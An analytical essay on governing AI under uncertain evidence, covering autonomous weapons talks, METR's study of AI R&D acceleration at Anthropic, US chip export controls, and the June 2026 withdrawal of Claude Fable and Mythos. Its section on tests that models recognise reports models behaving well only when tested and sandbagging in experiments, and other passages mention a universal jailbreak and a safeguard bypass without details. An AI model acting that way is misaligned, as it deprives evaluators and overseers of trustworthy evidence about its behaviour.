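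Even if the magazine's account is right, Lavender falls outside the experts' description of an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. A treaty based on that description would leave out one of the most consequential uses of AI in recent wars. Early rules always risk becoming outdated, but here the definition was out of date before any rule existed. This is also a reason to base the rule on how much judgement a person exercises over an attack, since that would cover both a drone that chooses its own target and an officer who approves a list without reading it.

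Governments know far more about military AI now than in 2014, as Kissinger's second premise would predict, but this knowledge has not brought them closer to a treaty. Fighting in Ukraine has shown campaigners that the danger is real, but it has also shown armies that the weapons work, which makes a ban harder. Armies never had such evidence for blinding lasers. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. They are right, but faster diplomacy would not have helped much with governments that did not want a treaty.

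It is less certain that governments lost a freedom they once had. The United States and Russia were already resisting a treaty in 2018, several years before the full-scale war in Ukraine, and either could have blocked one. If there was a good chance of a treaty, it probably came in the first few years of the talks, when many armies were still undecided. That chance then declined gradually, because resistance grew as armies bought the systems and learned to rely on them. The same kind of lock-in followed the deployment of MIRVs.

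A post on the ICRC law and policy blog suggests looking for a "viability window" for a ban. It argues that states are most likely to accept one when they think that the manufacture and use of the weapon are imminent and begin to fear that everyone will acquire it, and that they are not interested before then. The laser ban fits this well, because it followed within months of the first advertisements. Autonomous weapons fit less well, because they arrived in small steps, from missile defences to drones that finish an attack alone, and no single event showed governments that it was time to act. Governments also have to guess whether the window is open, and may find out only after it has closed. The idea is still a good reason to draft a text in advance, so that a government can use a short opportunity.

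### Rules for systems that keep changing

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the November outcome a "damp squib" that threatens human control, in a comment that Løvold quotes. She also doubts that a well-timed rule would be enough. She argues that developers keep retraining and adjusting AI systems, often with data from the battlefield, so there is no finished weapon for a rule to describe. Unlike a bullet, a targeting program that has passed a legal review may behave differently after an update, and the people who approved it may not be able to say how.

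If this is right, Kissinger's dilemma is worse for AI than for earlier weapons. Waiting would give a government good knowledge of a system that its forces had already replaced. It would also undermine the Pentagon's approach, because two reviews before a weapon enters service do not show what the weapon will do two years later. (The directive does call for further testing after some changes to a system, so its authors had seen part of the problem.)

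One reply is to write rules for what a weapon does, whatever software it contains. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, which it says bring their own risks, such as unexpected escalation, unreliable performance in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. It argues that high-level policy alone cannot deal with these risks and that regulation has to start from how AI models behave.

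In 2021 the ICRC proposed rules that a developer could not escape by changing a weapon's software. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets, the area and duration of operation, and the situations in which forces use them. If a drone may attack only armoured vehicles, inside a given area and for twenty minutes, the same limits would apply after every software update.

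The older rules give this reply some support. Britain got round the St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gram limit, which described a particular kind of object, by using another kind, but the preamble's description of suffering applied to the new bullet too. The laser protocol also bans an effect, permanent blindness, without banning lasers. But a rule about behaviour works only if someone can predict how the weapon will behave, and the 2025 paper lists unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings among the risks. A drone that recognised tanks correctly in every test may still mistake a tractor for a tank in a country where it was never tested. Fixed limits on area and time are easier to trust than a rule about recognising targets, because engineers can enforce them with ordinary software that does not learn.

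The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands set up in 2023, gave a different reply in its 2025 report. Under its approach, governments have to build responsibility into every stage of a system's life cycle, from design and testing to use and retirement. A military might, for instance, have to retest a system after each major update, record what it did in the field and withdraw it if its error rate rose above a set level. Schwarz's objection has less force against this approach, which assumes that the system will change and requires checks when it does.

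Such checks are slow, though, and an army at war may need to update its drones within weeks because the enemy has found a new way to jam them. The army that wants to use the weapon will also usually decide which updates are major. Other states would find it very hard to confirm that the army had carried out the tests, but they could see from the wreckage that a drone had attacked something outside its permitted area. Rules about behaviour are therefore better suited to a treaty between rivals. A government that wants to control its own forces is better served by rules for the life cycle, which it can adopt without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

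## What governments learn about AI by waiting

Governments learned a great deal about autonomous weapons during twelve years of talks in Geneva without getting much closer to a treaty. Kissinger's second premise, that relevant knowledge of a danger grows over time, seems to hold there. It holds less well for some of the things a government may want to know about AI. A defence ministry might ask what AI models can do now, what they will be able to do next, what rival states have, and what difference AI makes in war. By waiting since the beginning of 2025, governments have gained a fairly good answer to the first question, a partial answer to the second, and much less on the other two.

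### The evidence dilemma

People who work on AI policy know the problem mainly as the "evidence dilemma". The term comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts from around the world prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They expected policymakers to face sudden advances in AI without much scientific evidence about the risks. Early measures, they wrote, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities improved abruptly.

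The second edition changed how the report describes both acting early and waiting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that early measures may be harmful as well as useless, and that governments may entrench the ones that do not work. They describe the danger of waiting more mildly than the first edition did, as a society left "vulnerable". Neither edition recommends a policy, but the new wording makes early action look somewhat worse. The warning about entrenchment is the most useful addition, since a bad rule does far less damage if a government can repeal it.

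The dilemma is close to Kissinger's but has a different cause. Bengio and colleagues think evidence comes too slowly because AI changes faster than researchers can study it, while Kissinger thought the cause was that nobody can prove what an adversary intends. More researchers and better tests would help the study of AI keep up, but would do little to prove an adversary's intentions.

The evidence dilemma also lacks Kissinger's fourth premise, that successful prevention destroys the proof that it was needed. That premise applies to AI too. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no novice carries out a biological attack, nobody will know whether the safeguards prevented one.

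### What models can do now

A government that waited through 2025 learned a lot about AI's capabilities, including whether it could find flaws in software. In January of that year, according to Bengio, AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and with human help they had found one previously unknown flaw in widely used software. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By then, criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI in their operations.

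The measurements are becoming less reliable, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the capabilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older version of this test as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models now solve too many of the tasks for the result to be trustworthy. A test whose longest tasks take a person one day cannot distinguish a model that can handle two days of work from one that can handle two weeks.

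METR had a different problem measuring how much AI helps programmers. In early 2025, it had experienced developers do some tasks with AI and some without. The AI tools slowed them down by about 20%, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but it explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, so the experiment probably missed much of the benefit.

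A technology's effects may become harder to measure once it has spread. Researchers measure an effect by comparing people who have the technology with people who do not, and the second group may disappear. This complicates Collingridge's view that a society would see the effects by then, even if it could no longer easily change them.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results are less trustworthy. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier finding about the gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it actually helps.

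### Tests that models recognise

Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Such testing should be the easiest way to learn about a model without waiting for harm, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. In experiments, some models have also scored below their real ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

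A test provides weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give an attacker serious help. Its test catches such a model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves harmlessly when it does. It will pass 60% of the time instead of 20%, so a pass lowers the probability only to about 13%. If it recognises the test every time, a pass leaves the probability at 20%.

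In all these cases a failed test is still good evidence, so test awareness makes it harder to show that a model is safe but not much harder to show that one is dangerous. The figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in laboratory experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. But models are likely to get better at noticing tests as their other abilities improve. If they do, the evidence from a given test will get weaker over time, contrary to Kissinger's second premise.

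A model that behaves differently under observation blurs the distinction between Kissinger's kind of ignorance and Collingridge's. Unlike a rival state, a machine does not normally react to being watched. A model that does is more like the rival, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

Standard tests can miss failures even when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests. A government would have learned about those errors only by studying the models in use, after the public had started to rely on them.

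### How fast AI is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most complete study of the pace of AI progress inside a company. It examines whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If it is, governments have less time to decide than past progress would suggest.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that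 METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on a composite of many benchmark scores, and it depends a good deal on the method:

| What METR looked at | Result |
|---|---|
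| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Benchmark scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's sense of their own speed-up, in informal polls | About 12 times |

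The staff polls measure something else. An employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, then wait as long as before for the computers to run it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

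When AI progresses faster, what a government learns about it goes out of date sooner. Suppose an agency needs six months to test a model and publish the results. If AI progress doubled in speed, the report would be as far behind on publication as a year-old report used to be. If a law took three years to pass, AI would advance in that time as much as it used to in six.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.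 METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors do the same. But as the acceleration grows, the evidence becomes more valuable to competitors, and the company has more reason to withhold it. A government that relies on published evidence may therefore learn the least about AI during the periods when it is advancing fastest.

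Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter either. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Even Anthropic's staff, who had the most direct access to the facts, disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI and had to rely on conjecture.

Forecasts are even less certain. In January 2025, Bengio found that some experts thought the gravest risks from AI were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. Survey results have been too unstable to show which group is right. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in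 a similar survey a year earlier.

Bengio had a similar surprise. Between the end of writing on his report in December 2024 and its publication the next month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced results from its o3 model. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues still thought progress could plausibly stall by 2030, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically. METR's findings make an early stall look less likely, at least for tasks with clear answers. They provide much less evidence about open-ended work, and none about when an acceleration might end.

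New data can also fit two forecasts equally well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. This could be an acceleration, or it could reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so the total would have grown faster even if neither company had changed its pace.

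### What companies know and governments do not

Developers already know much of what governments want to know about AI, including what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the developers' work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

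Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates the gap between public and private information. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions are consistent, but an official who had only the public one would have thought the company was further from a factor of 2 than it was.

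In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a survey of people who used the model.

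METR depends on companies for access, which limits how well it can do a regulator's job. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities when METR was halfway through its work there. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead companies to deny it access in future.

Some governments have set up their own bodies to test AI models. Britain put an initial £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, a small fraction of what it costs to train one leading model. Both bodies have tested models before release under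 agreements with developers, so they know more about the models than the public does.

Testing still gives governments only a partial view of AI. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards for a wide range of requests, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The British government therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

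Governments also have secrets that the companies need. Bengio notes that a full assessment of the biological and chemical risks is difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. A company may know exactly what its model can explain about a pathogen but not which step has stopped past weapons programmes, and a defence laboratory that knows the step may be unfamiliar with the model.

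American officials in the 1940s could do little except guess when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. By contrast, the facts a government lacks about AI are often held by companies under its own jurisdiction. The government will not learn these facts by waiting, but it could learn them by legally requiring companies to report them.

### Rivals and military effects

Legal duties to report do not apply to rival states, and governments have not learned much about rivals' AI by waiting. Anyone can test the models that a rival's companies publish, but governments still rely on intelligence agencies and guesswork to assess the rival's military systems and unreleased models.

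Knowledge of AI's military effects has grown more slowly than knowledge of its capabilities. Hacking is the clearest case, because the two safety reports, published a year apart, cover the same question. In January 2025 Bengio found it unclear whether AI would change the balance between attackers and defenders. By February 2026 AI had become much better at finding software flaws, but Bengio and colleagues still could not say which side would gain more. The answer depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws that AI finds, which a test of the model does not measure.

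The military effects of AI also depend on how people use its advice. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and for its opposite, an unreasonable distrust of machines. In their experiment, released in 2023, participants tried to identify aircraft in a simulated national security task. They made a first choice, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

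Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

If officials and soldiers behave the same way, learning about AI could make decisions worse before it made them better. A ministry that had just run its first successful trials would be most at risk of trusting the system too much. The experiment is only suggestive, because it tested members of the public who had nothing at stake, and it compared people with different amounts of knowledge instead of following them as they learned. It also came before armies had much experience with the current kind of AI.

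Later work has looked at organisations as well as individuals. In 2024 Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can be highly automated, but the two services trained their crews to treat the automation differently. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down one British and one American aircraft. The comparison suggests that a ministry can learn about automation from its own accidents, but only after losses like these, and training for an older radar system may not suit an AI model that changes every few months.

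### How much evidence policy should require

If waiting produces only some kinds of knowledge, it is hard to say how much evidence a government should demand before it regulates. The question became a public dispute in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from the most expensive models. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, called for evidence-based AI policy and argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

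Governments have good reasons to wait for evidence before making rules about AI. A rule based on a wrong guess may burden useful work, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against.

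In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. There is also no data on a disaster that has never happened, and a run of successes can make engineers careless, as nine successful flights did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A government that acts only on the evidence it has will neglect the dangers that nobody has been able or willing to study.

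Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to list the ingredients on the packet is a process rule. They concede that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents all produce the missing evidence.

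Much of the case for waiting does not apply to a reporting rule, which imposes little burden, is easy to correct, and supplies information that governments would not get just by waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also has less force against such a rule, since a government can justify asking a company what its tests found without a meaningful estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It needs that estimate more when it is considering a ban, though a government that does nothing is also betting that the danger is small.

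Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that the paperwork would burden developers. They reply that the large companies have already promised to do most of it. The second is that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded people.

Process rules may produce poor evidence. METR judged that a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 did not support its own conclusion, and a legal duty to publish would not have improved the reasoning. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to describe dangers in documents that could later appear in court. The researchers want outsiders to examine the companies' documents, and courts to compare each company's records with those of its competitors. That would help, provided the outsiders had the skill and access to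 tell a good assessment from a bad one.

Their attack on the researchers' motives is less convincing. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco industry, and they show that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the original article did not disclose but should have. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying existing evidence. Comparable evidence does not yet exist for the worst harms from AI, and someone can honestly say so.

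The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and nineteen others argued in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it. The two sides still disagree, mostly about substantive limits and how long a government should wait for the new evidence before imposing them.

Governments have been slower to act on the measures that both sides accept. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues listed fifteen process measures and judged that Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a national AI institute, while the European Union had nine. Later that year California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to tell whether such laws were changing what companies do.

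## United States decisions on AI chips and frontier models, 2022 to 2026

The federal government has intervened in AI much more forcefully than California, and has twice done so on national security grounds with incomplete evidence. In October 2022, before most officials had seen what large AI models could do, it cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. In June 2026, it made an American company withdraw two AI models three days after their release, about two months after the company had announced what its technology could do.

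### What officials knew in October 2022

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. In 2022 the American company Nvidia designed most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made them with machines that only a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies could supply. The United States therefore had unusual freedom to act, since it could restrict a whole technology by regulating a few firms.

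On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls on civilian goods with military uses, began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and said it would normally refuse one. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make such chips. The bureau said China was using the chips to speed up military planning, to carry out surveillance that violated human rights, and to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

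Officials had some evidence for the military claim. That June, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had reported that American companies designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify in the Chinese military's public purchasing records. Officials also knew that AI models had been improving steadily as developers used more computing power.

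When the United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022, officials could not know how much a large AI model would help an army. ChatGPT came out nearly eight weeks later, and until then the best language models mainly interested researchers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a September speech that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The administration was acting on a forecast, which makes the controls a clear recent example of the kind of action Kissinger wanted.

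### Four years of revisions

The first version of the rule left a gap because it covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its two best chips, left their calculating speed almost unchanged, and sold the new versions to China as the A800 and H800. The bureau closed the gap a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of these chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used 2,048 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

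| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and American staff |
| October 2023 | New limits based on processing power, which cover the A800 and H800; licences required for many more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" sets limits on chip exports for most of the world and controls the most advanced closed models |
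| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will repeal the diffusion rule before companies have to comply |
| April to August 2025 | The government stops sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share, and the bureau starts to review applications case by case |
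| November 2026 | An interim rule on remote access |

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious revision. It sorted countries into three groups: about eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration said it would have stifled American innovation, and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, set out possibilities that included worldwide licensing without any groups, an end to exemptions for small orders, and controls aimed at places where smuggling was common. For China, the administration then made a series of decisions about particular chips.

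Remote access was a gap in the controls from the start. A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so rules about shipping them mostly do not apply. The November 2026 rule came four years after the first controls, although cloud computing was already common in 2022.

The revisions suggest that the government could correct a misdirected early measure, which mattered in the earlier calculation. But some corrections took a year or more, and Chinese buyers used the time to buy. After the Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment, months passed before their rules took effect. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, sold 29% of its systems by value to China that year, up from 14% in 2022. A government that announces a control early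 but enforces it late can therefore lose some of the freedom to act that it was trying to use.

The government can lift a ban on chip exports at any time, but it cannot take back a chip that a Chinese company has installed. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about dams therefore favours keeping the ban until more is known. But the ban also has effects that are hard to undo. If Chinese developers rewrite their software for Huawei's chips because they cannot buy Nvidia's, they may not switch back when the ban ends.

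### The evidence on the controls

Smuggling has been substantial, but estimates of its size vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. A number near the bottom of that range would mean the controls were working fairly well, while one near the top would be enough chips for several large data centres. The institute also found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia, a main route for smuggled chips.

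The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek's results in January 2025 persuaded many people that the chip controls had failed. But the previous summer, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

China has also made progress with its own chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor was more advanced than many American officials had thought China could make. Huawei has had more trouble producing AI chips in quantity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's AI chips also contained parts that TSMC had made for another customer without knowing they would go to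 Huawei, so Huawei's early output is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

### Timely action or a gift to Huawei

Supporters of the controls say that the Biden administration guessed right. It acted while China still depended on foreign chips, and within two months the technology had become far more important than most people had expected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's efficiency was about what the normal fall in costs would predict. He expected the controls to matter more as leading models came to need millions of chips, which China would find much harder to smuggle than thousands. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips.)

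Critics say the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with software that engineers already knew. Once they could no longer rely on Nvidia, they had a reason to help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50%. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department wrote the rules, had said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more.

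China was trying to become self-reliant in chips well before 2022. The government set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 made the effort more urgent. In 2025, after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Supporters of the controls can take this as proof that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance whatever the Americans sold. Critics can answer that Beijing stopped trusting American suppliers because of the controls.

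Settling the argument would require knowing what China would have done if the United States had kept selling it chips. A seven-month gap could mean that the controls kept Chinese companies from catching up, or that the controls made little difference because American companies had more money and a head start. Huawei's progress is also ambiguous, since nobody knows how good its chips would have been if Chinese developers had kept buying from Nvidia. Researchers often address this kind of problem by comparing many cases, but China is a single case, and the controls changed several times while other conditions were also changing.

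Whether the controls achieved their military purpose is even harder to assess. If they worked, some Chinese weapon is worse than it would have been or does not exist, and outsiders cannot observe that. This is Kissinger's fourth premise, but in his account critics can measure the harm done by an early action. Here Nvidia's lost sales are visible, but the harm that critics care about most, a stronger Huawei, is as much a conjecture as the benefit.

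On balance, acting in 2022 still looks defensible. The American advantage was large and likely to shrink, the government could loosen the rule later, and there was already good evidence that computing power mattered. How the government carried out the rule is harder to defend, because it left the enforcement staff small and the remote-access gap open. Officials could have foreseen both mistakes without knowing more about AI.

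### The order of June 2026

The second decision began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model could help defenders repair flaws and help attackers use them, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

In response, the White House prepared an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the event, but abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says the president had found that draft too regulatory, and that the only major change was to cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

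The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, officials also had to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

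The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model to those trusted partners. Public release could come later, though the period is often described as 30 days before public release. The order also says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

This was a fairly mild measure, and it would supply information that the government could not get by waiting. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, defended it on those grounds. The institute said that companies such as OpenAI were already giving trusted defenders access to models before the public, and that the order would standardise the practice and give the government more information. Casper and colleagues had made a similar case for rules that produce evidence, but they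 wanted the public to see the evidence too.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and almost eight weeks before the framework was due. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

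On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

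The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict chip sales to China, but they usually concern particular customers, and this one covered every foreigner in the world.

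Export law was probably not designed to control the use of a model over the internet. Export controls work best on things that cross a border, such as a chip or a file, whereas a person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit. It notes that the diffusion rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but that the Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025. Although the category might not have covered ordinary use of a model over the internet, it would have given officials a published rule to build on when they wanted one thirteen months after the repeal.

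Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, although the safeguard also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

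The government may have acted on weak evidence. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also reproduce the report's one example of exploiting a flaw. If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from an attacker. Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the problem, but other researchers can test its claim. Anthropic says that government researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

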